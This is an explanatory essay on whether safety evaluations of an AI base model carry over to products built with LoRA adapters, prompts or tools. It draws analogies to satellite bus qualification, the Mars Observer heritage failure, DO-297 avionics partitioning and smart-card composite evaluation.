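# Certifying AI base models and their add-ons separately, compared with satellite bus qualification

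## Satellite buses and AI base models: what is reused and what is certified

Satellite makers commonly build a spacecraft from two parts, a bus and a payload. The bus is a standard platform that supplies structure, power, heat control, pointing and communications. The payload is the equipment that carries out the customer's mission, such as a camera or a radio relay. Once a maker has shown that its bus design survives launch and orbit, it can sell the same design to many customers without gathering that test evidence again.

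AI companies build products in a similar way. A developer trains a large general model and tests it for safety. Other teams then adapt it to a task by adding trained weights, a prompt or a tool. Safety testing is slow and costly, and hundreds of products may use the same model, so it would be convenient if each product's maker could rely on the evidence from the model's tests and test only the addition. Whether that is sound depends on what the evidence covers and how the addition affects the model. Satellite engineers have long had to document both, so their practice is worth learning first.

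### The bus and its payload

A satellite bus typically provides power generation and storage, thermal control, pointing control, navigation and timing, communications, propulsion, and the computing that handles commands and data, according to NASA's survey of the small-satellite market as of January 2026. About sixty organisations in the survey will carry a customer's equipment on a spacecraft they operate, and many companies sell the bus outright. Some of these companies modify the bus heavily for each buyer, while others sell a standard bus with little customisation to keep costs down.

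The interface makes reuse possible. A provider tells the customer how heavy the payload may be, where its centre of gravity may lie and which spaces it must keep clear of. The provider also specifies the limits on average and peak power (including the surge when the equipment switches on), how much heat the bus can carry away, the data rate, and how steadily the spacecraft will point. Bus designers can treat a camera that stays within these limits much like any other payload with the same mass and power draw.

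According to NASA, the work that typically remains after buying a proven bus includes defining and verifying the interface between payload and bus, qualifying the spacecraft for its environment, obtaining licences, and commissioning the satellite in orbit.

### Testing a design and testing a unit

A satellite bus can fail because its design is too weak for the job, or because a technician left a bad solder joint in one copy of a sound design. Space engineers test for these problems separately and use different terms for the two kinds of test. In Europe, the terms come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations.

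ECSS's *Glossary of terms* (2023) defines qualification as showing that a product meets its qualification margins, meaning that the design works under conditions more severe than the worst expected in service. Acceptance is the customer's agreement that a delivered product matches its specification and is free of defects. Acceptance tests check each flight unit for bad workmanship and flawed material. Protoflight testing serves for both qualification and acceptance on a single unit, which then flies.

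ECSS's *Space engineering Testing* (2022) sets the levels. For an item such as an electronics box they are normally these:

| | Unit under test | Random vibration, on each of three axes | Temperature limits in vacuum | Temperature cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | A dedicated model | Expected maximum plus 3 decibels, 2 minutes | Design range plus 10 °C at each end | 8 |
| Acceptance | Every flight unit | Expected maximum, 1 minute | Design range plus 5 °C at each end | 4 |
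| Protoflight | The first flight unit | Expected maximum plus 3 decibels, 1 minute | Design range plus 10 °C at each end | 4 |

Adding three decibels roughly doubles the vibration power. Two minutes at that level on each axis uses up some of the hardware's life, and ECSS considers a qualification model "overtested" and so does not intend it for flight. A protoflight unit is tested at the same level for half the time. Some tests are still too harsh for it, so ECSS assigns the life, burst-pressure and electrostatic-discharge tests to a separate model.

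The protoflight approach suits an organisation that builds one of a kind. NASA's *Payload Test Requirements* (2023) takes it as the agency's baseline, with one spacecraft that both qualifies the design and carries out the mission. (That standard uses "payload" for the whole spacecraft, which can trip up a newcomer. ECSS uses the word for the instruments that perform the user's mission, and that is the more helpful sense here.)

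Landsat 9, an American Earth-observation satellite launched in September 2021, combined a bus based on earlier designs with instruments that were tested separately. Northrop Grumman, which built the satellite, says in *Landsat 9* that the design draws on its flight-proven LEOStar-3 platform and, in large part, on the earlier Landsat 8. The customer supplied two instruments, one for visible to shortwave-infrared light and one for thermal infrared. According to NASA's *Landsat 9 Mission Details*, other teams built and tested the instruments before shipping them to Northrop Grumman, where technicians mounted them on the bus. The whole satellite then went through repeated extremes of heat and cold in a vacuum chamber, followed by acoustic, vibration and electromagnetic tests.

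Reusing a bus with a flight record saved Northrop Grumman much of the work of designing one and proving the design from scratch. The assembled satellite still went through a full environmental test campaign, even though its instruments had already passed their own tests. Engineers decide case by case how much testing to repeat when a design changes.

### Base models, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs in each layer. A base model is a general AI model on which companies build several products. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a narrower set of examples, such as legal contracts or clinical notes.

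In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, so each product becomes a separate model as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* how much storage this would require for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. One copy takes about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned versions would take 35 terabytes. They proposed using an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a base model whose own weights stay fixed. In one of their set-ups, each adapter took 35 megabytes, so the base and a hundred adapters together took about 354 gigabytes. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, has since become the most common kind of adapter.

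LoRA replaces a weight matrix W of the base with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W' is the matrix that the finished product uses. W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the matrix BA has the same shape as W and the two add entry by entry. The developer picks the rank r, a small whole number, and the constant α sets how strongly the adapter's change counts. Training adjusts only A and B, so W stays fixed. B starts at zero, so the finished product is identical to the base before training, and every later difference comes from the training examples.

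A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million. At rank 8, the value used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as the layer.

A developer can keep the adapter in its own file and add its contribution while the model runs, or compute W' once and store the result. The second option, called merging, adds the weight changes of one or more adapters into a single model. A merged model runs as fast as the base did, and subtracting the adapter's change restores the base. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes LoRA matrices as "pluggable", which is close to the language used for a payload on a satellite bus. It also reviews methods that mix several of these matrices to handle new tasks.

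The AI developer's job is easier in some respects. A satellite maker reuses a design but builds new hardware each time, and must check it for defects such as bad solder joints. An AI developer can reuse the weight file itself, because copies are identical bit for bit. Checking a copy only requires comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change when the file does. Testing also doesn't wear a model out, so the copy that went through the harshest evaluation can go to customers the next day. The developer therefore doesn't need the protoflight compromise between testing a unit hard and keeping it fit for use.

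A base model with an adapter is a new design, not another unit of a qualified one. Acceptance-style checks confirm that the right files are in place, but they don't show how the base model and adapter behave together.

### The inheritance claim

Suppose a company wants to sell a clinical assistant that drafts discharge letters and answers doctors' questions about a patient's record. It licenses a general model that the developer has already evaluated for safety, and trains a LoRA adapter on clinical text. It wants to count the developer's evaluations as evidence about its own product. Inheritance means counting evidence gathered on the base model as evidence about the base with its add-on. An add-on is anything attached to the base to specialise it, whether an adapter, an output module, a prompt or a tool.

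Put exactly, the claim the company needs is this:

> If the base has property P under conditions E, and the add-on meets its interface contract, then the base with the add-on has P under E.

An interface contract is a written statement of what each part may assume about the other and must guarantee to it. On a satellite, P might be that every battery stays within its temperature limits, E a particular launch and orbit, and the contract a cap on the heat that the payload gives off. Three things have to hold for the claim to go through:

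1. The base is unchanged from the version that produced the evidence.
2. The conditions of use are still E.
3. The add-on affects the base only through the contract.

Keeping the base unchanged is easy for a company that holds its own copy of the weights, but many companies do not. Apple let app developers train LoRA adapters for its models, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes, and tied each version of the training toolkit to a specific version of the system model. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer notes that adapters need retraining whenever the base model changes and asks for the next toolkit. The reply is that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. Any tests that developer had run on the old adapter and base were evidence about a product that could not move to the new system.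 Satellite buyers face a milder form of this problem. NASA lists one EnduroSat bus as qualified for low Earth orbit in its 3,500-watt version but still under development in its 7,000-watt version.

Changes in conditions are easier to miss. NASA's tables record the maturity of a bus by destination. One bus from Aerospacelab has flown in low Earth orbit and is under development for the much higher geostationary orbit, where a buyer could not rely on the low-orbit record alone. Similarly, the evaluators of the clinical assistant's base model may have used short questions from members of the public. When a hospital doctor instead pastes in forty pages of abbreviated notes and asks about drug doses, E has changed even before anyone has trained an adapter.

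The analogy is weakest at the contract between base and adapter. LoRA leaves the base's weight matrix W fixed, much as bolting on a camera leaves a satellite bus unchanged, but the product never uses W alone. For an input x, the base's layer computes Wx. With the adapter attached, it computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, and that sum feeds every layer after it. The formula has no equivalent of a spacecraft's keep-out zone, which would mark off a region of the base's behaviour that the adapter cannot reach.

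The adapter's small size also gives little assurance. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a task, in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can take, but not how large the change is in any of them. A developer could write a contract that caps the size of BA, but it is hard to predict from that cap what the model will tell a patient, in the way that a thermal engineer can calculate temperature from watts.

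### What kind of property is at stake

How much this matters depends on P, and the properties that people hope to inherit are of quite different sorts.

Some are facts about origin: what data the developer trained on, who had access to the weights, and how the developer guarded them against theft and tampering. No adapter can change these facts. If the base's training data excluded private medical records, that remains true after an adapter is added, and the clinical company can repeat the statement word for word, provided it refers only to the base. The adapter has its own origin, which the base's file doesn't cover. This matters in practice because companies can use adapters trained elsewhere. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing number of ready-trained LoRA modules on public sites. A company that downloads one takes on training data and security practices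 that the base's developer never saw.

Limits on capability are less likely to hold once an add-on is attached. Suppose the developer's evaluators tested the base model thoroughly and concluded that it could not give useful help in making a dangerous pathogen. Fine-tuning could undermine that upper bound, because its purpose is to make a model better at something. An adapter trained on hospital microbiology reports might improve abilities close to the one that worried the evaluators. A tool that searches the research literature could do the same without changing the model's weights. The bound has a fair chance of carrying over if the evaluators fine-tuned the model and gave it tools themselves, and did so more aggressively than the clinical company will. Their result would then include something like a qualification margin, which it would lack if they had only typed questions into the unmodified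 model.

Of the three, behaviour such as refusing harmful requests looks the least likely to survive an add-on. Evaluators often measure it as a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Developers commonly instil refusals through further training, and further training by someone else can weaken them, even unintentionally. The base model's refusal rate is measured on W, so it may not hold for the clinical assistant, which runs on W'.

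The company may not want to keep all of that behaviour. A general model should be cautious when a stranger asks how much of a sedative would kill an adult. A hospital pharmacist who asks the same thing is probably checking a prescription, so a refusal would be a fault in the product. For requests like these, the base model's refusal rate is the wrong target even if the adapter preserves it perfectly, and the company has to specify a new property and test for it.

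## How engineers add a payload to a qualified satellite bus

When a satellite maker sells a proven bus to a new customer, its engineers must work out which of the old test results still apply. Suppose a company wants to fly a 50-kilogram camera on a 500-kilogram bus that has already flown with other payloads. The engineers first compare the new mission with the limits they qualified the bus for. They then agree on an interface document with the camera's builder, classify each item by its history, run the tests required for each class, and test the assembled satellite.

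### Comparing the mission with the bus's limits

The bus maker records what its qualification covered: launch vibration and noise, temperatures, radiation, years in orbit, and the mass and position of the payload. The new mission has its own value for each. A change of rocket is a common source of trouble.

Suppose the maker qualified the bus at 3 decibels above the vibration expected on its usual rocket, and the customer's rocket shakes 2 decibels harder in one frequency band. In that band, the old test level is still above the expected vibration, but by 1 decibel instead of 3. If the band is below 1,000 hertz, ECSS allows the shaker to run up to 1 decibel below its target, so the real margin could be zero. The bus may well survive the launch, but the maker hasn't qualified it for this rocket.

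The payload can also change the conditions on the satellite. Under ECSS standards, engineers set the vibration level for each box from measurements or predictions at the points where it attaches to the satellite. A heavy camera alters how the structure moves, so a box next to it may vibrate more than it did on earlier flights, even on the same rocket.

### Agreeing the interface and its budgets

The bus maker and the camera's builder next write an interface control document, which neither can change alone. In it they fix the bolt pattern, the connectors, the supply voltage and the data format. They also set budgets, which limit how much of each shared resource the payload may use. This is the satellite version of an interface contract. For the illustrative camera, the budgets might be these:

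| Resource | Bus can offer | Camera needs | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 60 kg | 50 kg | 10 kg |
| Average power | 120 W | 90 W | 30 W |
| Peak power | 250 W | 180 W | 70 W |
| Heat passed into the bus | 40 W | 30 W | 10 W |
| Data sent to the ground each day | 90 GB | 75 GB | 15 GB |

(The 90 gigabytes assume a link of 300 megabits per second and 40 minutes a day in view of a ground station.)

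These budgets are easy to check because the quantities add. Two payloads that each draw 50 watts draw 100 watts together, and the bus maker needs to know little else about them. Engineers keep some of each resource in reserve because early estimates tend to grow.

Pointing is harder to budget. From 600 kilometres up, a pixel that covers 1 metre of ground spans an angle of about 1.67 microradians. If the customer tolerates a blur of a quarter of a pixel, the camera's line of sight can shake by at most about 0.42 microradians during an exposure. This fast shaking, called jitter, comes partly from the bus's reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite, and partly from the camera's cooling pump. Independent vibrations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 0.3 microradians from the wheels and 0.2 from the pump make about 0.36, which is within the limit.

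That sum can be wrong even if the wheel and the camera both meet their own specifications. If a wheel reaches a speed at which its slight imbalance shakes the camera at the camera's natural frequency, the wheels' share might grow tenfold, to 3 microradians, which would smear the picture over 1.8 metres of ground.

Other shared subsystems have similar weak points:

- **Heat.** A camera can stay within its 40-watt allowance and still overheat the battery if its warmest part sits on the same panel.
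- **Power.** The surge when the camera switches on can pull down the supply voltage for a few milliseconds, long enough to restart a computer elsewhere on the satellite.
- **Radio interference.** An oscillator running at 525.1 megahertz has a third harmonic near 1,575 megahertz, where a GPS receiver listens for signals much weaker than the leak.

Engineers can catch part of this before assembly. ECSS has manufacturers measure each box's switch-on surge and the ripple and spikes it puts on its power lines. Makers of radio equipment also check for leakage or sensitivity at selected frequencies, which may include the bands the satellite uses to receive signals. Such tests give each box an emission limit and a tolerance limit, and a designer can leave a gap between them. The tests can't cover every way one box can affect another once both are bolted to the same structure.

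### A resonance that neither part has alone

Vibration shows most clearly why budgets aren't enough. In a model far simpler than a real satellite, the 500-kilogram bus is a single block on a spring, with a natural frequency of 50 hertz. The 50-kilogram camera is another block on its own spring, also at 50 hertz. Each team has tested its own part and found one resonance at 50 hertz. The engineers then bolt the camera to the bus.

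Let m be the camera's mass divided by the bus's, here 0.1, and let f₀ be 50 hertz. The joined structure vibrates naturally at frequencies f, and it helps to write λ for f²/f₀². If x is how far the bus moves and y how far the camera moves, Newton's second law gives one equation for each block:

(1 + m − λ)x = my

(1 − λ)y = x

Putting the second into the first leaves λ² − (2 + m)λ + 1 = 0, so

f²/f₀² = 1 + m/2 ± √(m + m²/4)

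With m = 0.1 the two values are about 0.730 and 1.370, which correspond to 42.7 and 58.5 hertz. At the lower frequency the camera swings 3.7 times as far as the bus, in the same direction. At the higher frequency it swings 2.7 times as far, in the opposite direction. There is no longer a resonance at 50 hertz. Both teams would have thought a rocket that shakes hard near 43 hertz and gently at 50 was harmless.

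An engineer can't predict the two resonances from the mass budget alone. Treating the camera as dead weight would give a single resonance at 50/√1.1, or 47.7 hertz. Making the camera much lighter helps only somewhat, because the gap between the two frequencies shrinks roughly with the square root of the camera-to-bus mass ratio. A camera with a hundredth of the bus's mass still produces resonances at 47.6 and 52.6 hertz.

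Separating the frequencies works better. If the builder stiffens the camera's mount until the camera alone resonates at 100 hertz, the joined structure resonates at about 47 and 106 hertz. At about 47 hertz, the camera moves only 1.3 times as far as the bus, so the dead-weight estimate is nearly right. Bus makers therefore commonly specify a minimum natural frequency for the payload as well as a maximum mass.

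Real structures have hundreds of resonances, so engineers use coupled loads analysis. The bus maker and the camera's builder each make a computer model of their own part, then reduce it to the motion at the attachment points and a limited set of natural vibrations. The launch company joins these models to its own model of the rocket and applies the forces of lift-off, wind gusts and engine shutdown. The calculation gives the accelerations and forces throughout the combined structure, and each team compares them with the loads it designed for. If a load is too high, a team stiffens a bracket or changes a mount, and the launch company repeats the calculation. Engineers later shake the real hardware and correct the models where measured resonances differ from the predicted ones.

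The analysis also affects how engineers run the vibration test. A shaker at full strength near a resonance can load the structure far more than flight will, so they reduce the input there, which is called notching. ECSS requires approval for notching from the customer and, when relevant, the launch authority. Someone who relied on the two separate tests would put the notch at 50 hertz, where the joined satellite has no resonance, and would shake it at full strength at its actual resonances, 42.7 and 58.5 hertz.

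Coupled loads analysis is probably the best example in satellite engineering of assuring a whole from evidence about its parts. Engineers know the law that governs how the parts combine, and most structures respond nearly in proportion to the force on them. The weights of a base model and an adapter add exactly, but engineers have no comparable rule for calculating the combined model's answers from separate tests of the two.

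### Classifying each item by its history

Once the engineers know the conditions that each item will face, they can decide how much of its old evidence to keep. In its verification standard, ECSS (2018) sorts products into four categories by heritage, meaning their history of earlier qualification and use:

| Category | The item | Qualification needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Off the shelf and unmodified, already qualified under conditions at least as severe as the new project's, from the same manufacturer using the same tools and processes | None |
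| B | Off the shelf and unmodified, but qualified under less severe or different conditions | Delta qualification, decided case by case |
| C | Off the shelf with modifications | Delta or full qualification, including testing, depending on the effect of the change |
| D | Newly designed | Full qualification |

Delta qualification is the limited extra testing needed when a qualified item changes or is used in new conditions. On the example satellite, the radio might be in category A. A battery that now runs hotter would be in category B, and a panel with new holes for the camera's bolts would be in category C. If the camera is a new design, it belongs in category D.

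Category C is broad because ECSS counts a change of parts, materials, tools, procedures, supplier or manufacturer as a modification. A maker that buys the same resistor from a different factory has modified the product, even though the drawing is the same.

The amount of delta qualification depends on how far the new requirements go beyond those the unit was qualified to meet. For the rocket that shakes 2 decibels harder, the maker might vibrate a unit, normally a dedicated one, at the new level and keep the existing thermal evidence. ECSS considers a qualification model necessary only for new hardware or for a delta qualification, so a category A item doesn't need one.

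Engineers can also qualify an item "by similarity", arguing on paper that it is close enough to one that has already passed. ECSS allows this only for items in category A, or in category B if the difference is too small to need testing. The reference item must not itself have qualified by similarity. Otherwise, a maker could justify each new valve by its resemblance to the last one until the newest had little in common with the valve that was tested.

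The categories apply fairly directly to the clinical assistant described earlier. An unmodified base model moved from public questions to hospital records resembles a category B item, because its evaluators tested it under different conditions. With an adapter, it resembles a category C item. To claim category A, a developer would have to show that neither the model nor its use had changed in a way that matters.

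Evidence can lapse after qualification as well. ECSS requires the supplier and customer to agree how much to verify again after any of the following:

- a failure and repair
- an unplanned disassembly or disconnection
- refurbishment, maintenance or a design change
- a change in the requirements
- storage for longer than the qualified period
- a decision to fly hardware that served as a qualification model

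The supplier then marks the affected requirements as open in its verification record, and they stay open until the customer agrees that the new evidence is enough. This prevents anyone from relying on an earlier pass by default while its validity is in dispute.

When a design changes after qualification, ECSS requires a configuration control board to meet and decide which qualification tests to repeat, and gives no formula for deciding. But if solar arrays have been in storage for more than two years, the supplier must repeat their electrical function and performance test before flight.

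### The loss of Mars Observer

NASA's Mars Observer illustrates the risk of relying on flight heritage without testing how far it applies. The spacecraft launched in September 1992, and NASA lost contact with it on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) spent the rest of the year investigating the loss.

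NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, had chosen a bus design derived from American military weather satellites, which orbited the Earth. The plan was to modify a production-line spacecraft slightly, at modest cost, and to build a series of missions on it. Over eight years, the launch vehicle changed from the Space Shuttle to a Titan III rocket, NASA cancelled the follow-on missions, and the cost doubled. According to the board, engineers altered many systems so much that they lost their heritage. Others kept their heritage but should have been requalified for a three-year voyage between planets. In today's ECSS terms, the project treated too many category B and C items as category A.

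The board thought a set of check valves most probably caused the loss of Mars Observer. The spacecraft's main engines burned a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. Helium, fed through partly shared plumbing, pushed both out of their tanks. The check valves let the helium through and kept propellant from flowing back. The project accepted the valves by similarity because they had flown on the manufacturer's earlier programmes.

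On an Earth satellite, the valves were meant to work for only five days, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. In February 1992 managers decided to leave the tanks unpressurised until the spacecraft approached Mars, because early pressurisation had caused problems on other spacecraft. The valves so had to hold back oxidiser for eleven months in the cold.

At the board's request, JPL tested valves identical to those on board. The results, extrapolated to eleven months, implied that one or two grams of oxidiser could have seeped through even if every valve worked. The board calculated that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line was a serious concern. When the spacecraft opened the helium supply, the gas could have swept the oxidiser into the fuel, and the reaction could have burst the thin titanium tube. Escaping helium would then have set the spacecraft spinning at perhaps 30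 to 50 degrees a second. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, this spin would have triggered an emergency mode that interrupted the stored commands, so the transmitter would never have come back on.

Nobody has proved this account. The US Air Force ran mixing tests in similar plumbing, and most caused no surge in pressure, but one with four grams of oxidiser produced pressures of thousands of pounds per square inch. The board did not rule out three other causes: a failed pressure regulator, a part shot out of an explosive valve, and a short circuit in the power supply.

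The board couldn't narrow down the possible causes because the transmitter was off at the time, also because of a missing test. Opening the helium supply meant firing small explosive valves. The project hadn't qualified the transmitter's amplifier tubes for the shock, so the flight team switched the transmitter off for ten minutes to protect them. The board called the decision not to qualify the tubes an error, and thought the cause would very likely be known if the telemetry had been on.

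The investigators concluded that the programme had placed "far too much reliance on heritage" in hardware, software and procedures. They called the reliance on the check valves a "heritage trap", and applied the same term to software written for Earth orbit. They could find no direct link between the programme's general weaknesses and the loss. The check-valve theory is therefore a plausible example of misplaced inheritance, but the case for retesting doesn't depend on it, because the valves did leak in JPL's tests.

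The project had treated its new parts more strictly than its inherited ones. The main propellant tanks were a new design, and their maker qualified them for this mission. The valves were inherited, and the project relied on their record from a different kind of flight.

JPL recorded the lesson in its *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) and recommended an "inheritance review" for reused designs, hardware and software. Reviewers compare the earlier use with the planned one, check the inherited item's known problems, and decide whether it needs more testing. JPL also recommended another review whenever the mission changes in a major way. Such a review would need to catch changes like the February 1992 decision, which altered the timing of one operation but not the valves. A review that looked only for modified parts would have missed it.

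### Secondary payloads that need only do no harm

The owner of a spacecraft may not care whether every payload works. If a university puts an instrument in spare room on a commercial satellite, the university bears the risk that the instrument fails, so long as it doesn't damage the satellite. For such cases the industry has a narrower standard called "do no harm".

*Mission Assurance Guidelines for Mission Risk Classes and Do No Harm* (Juranek, McMurray and colleagues, 2023) describes five levels of risk for American space missions. Class A is for critical national systems and allows the least risk that is practical. Class D is typically for experiments that last a year or less. Do no harm is the level below Class D, where NASA doesn't regard mission failure as a formal mishap. The bus, the main payload and a secondary payload on the same satellite can each have a different class.

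The host's engineers might ask for evidence that the university's instrument will stay switched off during launch, that a fuse will isolate it if it shorts, that no piece will come loose, that its glue won't give off vapour that fogs the camera's lens, and that it won't jam the radio. They don't need evidence that it will return useful data.

The do-no-harm standard is narrower in scope but no less strict. Juranek and colleagues list do-no-harm requirements among the areas where even a Class C or D programme may need to accept less risk than usual, closer to the level for Class A, so a cheap instrument with modest goals can still need demanding tests of its fuse.

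The "do no harm" principle works when engineers can list the ways the payload could harm its host and block each one. Physical separation, fuses, covers and a switch controlled by the bus all help. Engineers might be able to make a similar list for an AI tool that runs outside the base model. A LoRA adapter is harder because no switch isolates its harmful effects from its useful ones.

### Testing the assembled satellite

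After the separate tests, engineers put the satellite together and test it as a whole. ECSS sets a different baseline for a qualification model than for later flight satellites of the same design, although each project adapts the list:

| Test on the assembled satellite | Qualification model | Later flight satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, function, performance, mission operations and polarity | Yes | Yes |
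| Hot and cold extremes in vacuum | 4 cycles | 3 cycles, with one more in reserve |
| Thermal balance | Yes | No |
| Acoustic noise or random vibration, where the project calls for it | Expected maximum plus 3 decibels, 2 minutes | Expected maximum, 1 minute |
| Static load | Yes, unless the maker has tested the structure separately | No |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Full test | Conducted emissions and grounding only |
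| Interference among the satellite's own equipment | Yes | Yes |

Some faults, such as polarity errors, appear only after assembly. A technician can mount a sensor the wrong way round, or a programmer can reverse a sign, and each part will still pass its own test. On the finished satellite, a control loop that should slow a rotation will speed it up. ECSS warns that such an error in the safe mode, the fallback a satellite enters when something goes wrong, can cause the loss of the satellite. The polarity test checks the chain from the sensor through the software to the actuator.

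A satellite that adds a new camera to a qualified bus differs from the one that was qualified, so makers often test the first one as a protoflight unit. ECSS then recommends that its boxes should already have passed their acceptance tests, which presumes that their designs are qualified. The evidence that carries over is mostly about the boxes and the structure, so engineers need new evidence for the combination.

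If the whole satellite won't fit in the test chamber, ECSS allows engineers to test the bus and the payload as separate modules, but they must use simulators to reproduce the effects of whatever is missing. A simulator may be a dummy mass, a heater, an electrical load or software. Its usefulness depends on how well the engineers understand the missing part, and it won't reproduce interactions they haven't thought of. Aircraft engineers can limit such interactions in software by partitioning a shared computer, but a satellite's structure, power supply and radiators can't be separated as strictly.

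The savings from a proven bus are still large. If the fuel tank, wheels and structure stay in category A, the customer needn't pay to repeat their burst, life and static-load tests. But the customer, like everyone else who flies the same bus, inherits any flaw those tests missed. ECSS's baseline also requires every fully assembled satellite, even the tenth copy of an unchanged design, to go through tests of function, polarity, temperature extremes in vacuum and interference among its own equipment.

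## When separately certified software parts can be combined

Satellite engineers test every assembled spacecraft because its parts affect each other physically. Software parts affect each other through memory, processor time and messages, and a computer can strictly limit how much memory and time each part gets. Aircraft and smart-card makers certify software in parts. They still check the finished product, but they repeat much less of the earlier work.

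### Adding applications to a shared aircraft computer

Older airliners have a separate computer for each function, such as managing fuel or controlling cabin pressure. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions run as applications on one shared platform, made up of the hardware and its operating system. Different companies may supply the platform and the applications. Sharing adds the risk that a fault in the platform or in one application could disable several functions at once.

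The usual procedure comes from DO-297, guidance that the American standards body RTCA published in 2005. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to get an IMA system approved. Four of its tasks lead to approval on an aircraft:

| Task | What the companies show | Can another aircraft project reuse the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Module acceptance | The platform provides its services, keeps applications apart, and has a manual stating its limits | Yes |
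| 2. Application acceptance | The application works and stays within the platform's limits | Yes |
| 3. System acceptance | The whole set of applications fits on the platform as configured | No |
| 4. Aircraft integration | The system works on this aircraft | No |

Under the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), the agency accepts an application only after accepting the modules it depends on, and a system only after accepting all its applications. If a supplier wants to reuse a module or application, the FAA can issue an acceptance letter for it. The FAA then needn't review that component's evidence again for the next aircraft if the component is unchanged, the new use is within the letter's limits, and the agency's engineer has no concerns. The FAA doesn't issue these letters for whole systems or installations.

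The limits form the component's usage domain. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft revision of the guidance, issued on 4 May 2026 (ARSA, 2026), defines a usage domain as an exhaustive list of conditions that users must meet for a module to keep its documented characteristics. A platform's usage domain might include how much memory each application may use and which settings the integrator may change. It is the aviation version of an interface contract, but it covers the computer's internal workings in far more detail than a satellite's power and mass budgets do.

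Each letter covers one version of a component, and any change to the component makes the letter invalid. Software that moves to a newer processor from the same family is no longer on "the same target hardware", so the applicant has to show again how it meets every software objective. A component counts as new if it has no letter and its maker didn't plan for reuse. The FAA can also cancel a letter, for example if the component contributed to an accident. New projects then can't reuse that version, and a separate order deals with aircraft that already fly with it.

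EASA's *Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) rules out these letters in Europe because the agency certifies only particular aircraft, changes to them, and equipment it has formally authorised. Under the American draft, too, the company seeking approval must still show that each component suits the new system, however much credit it gets for earlier work.

### Partitioning a processor

Reusing software parts on a shared computer depends on partitioning, an enforced separation that stops one part from altering another's memory, timing or outputs. Under the FAA's draft, this separation must hold even when hardware fails or a design contains errors, and it should be as strong as if each function ran on its own hardware.

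A processor schedule shows how this works for timing. In this made-up example, the platform repeats a cycle of 50 milliseconds and gives each application a fixed slot:

| Slot in each cycle | Application | Longest run time |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 ms | Flight-control monitor | 12 ms |
| 15–25 ms | Cabin pressure | 7 ms |
| 25–40 ms | Fuel management | 11 ms |
| 40–50 ms | Empty | |

Suppose the aircraft maker adds a maintenance logger, which needs at most 8 milliseconds, to the empty slot. Every other application starts exactly when it did before, so the old timing evidence still applies. If a bug sends the logger into an endless loop, a hardware timer interrupts it at the 50-millisecond mark and the flight-control monitor starts on time. On a computer that ran each program to the end, a logger that took 30 milliseconds would make the monitor 20 milliseconds late.

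Memory needs its own protection, so the processor gives each application a range of addresses and blocks writes outside it. Applications can still affect each other through shared hardware. The logger may fill the processor's cache, a small fast memory, with its own data, so the flight-control monitor has to fetch data from slower memory when its turn comes. The monitor's slot has room for a delay of 2 milliseconds but not 4. If the engineers emptied the cache first when they measured the 12 milliseconds, they have already allowed for this delay.

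All this is meant to achieve what DO-297 calls "composability", which means that adding an application doesn't invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already there. The draft therefore lets a company verify each application separately on the platform, without repeating the verification on the full set. The integrator still checks that the applications together stay within the usage domain and that the configuration gives each one the resources requested for it.

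Partitioning doesn't prevent one application from sending another incorrect data. If the cabin application sends the fuel application a wrong temperature, the value still arrives on time and in the right format, and the fuel application uses it. The FAA makes an exception for this kind of functional coupling when it describes how independently companies can verify applications. The exception would matter a great deal for an AI tool, because an operating system can keep the tool's memory apart from the base model's, but the text that the tool returns still becomes part of the model's input.

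### Putting an application on a certified chip

A bank card typically combines a chip from one company with software from another. The chip maker sells the same chip to many card makers, and it would be wasteful for each of them to have it evaluated again. Card makers avoid this with composite evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018) sets out the method, which works roughly as follows:

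1. A laboratory evaluates the chip, including by attacking it, and a certification body issues a certificate.
2. The chip maker gives the software developer a statement of the chip's security properties and a guide to using them.
3. The chip's laboratory writes a report for the card's laboratory on the weaknesses it looked for and the attacks it tried.
4. The card's laboratory checks that the software follows the guide and that the card contains the certified versions with the right settings. It then tests the finished card's functions and attacks the card as a whole.

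The laboratory evaluating the card reuses the chip's certificate and attack results, and doesn't need to know in detail how the chip maker developed the chip. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), the software developer receives the guide but not the attack report, which may contain trade secrets. This lets companies that don't fully trust each other share evidence, and a developer of AI base models might want a similar arrangement.

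The guide matters because many of the chip's defences work only if the software uses them. For example, a chip may set a warning flag when someone disturbs its power supply to make it skip an instruction, but the flag gives no protection if the software never reads it. The chip's certificate therefore supports the claim that the chip resists certain attacks, provided that the software follows the guide.

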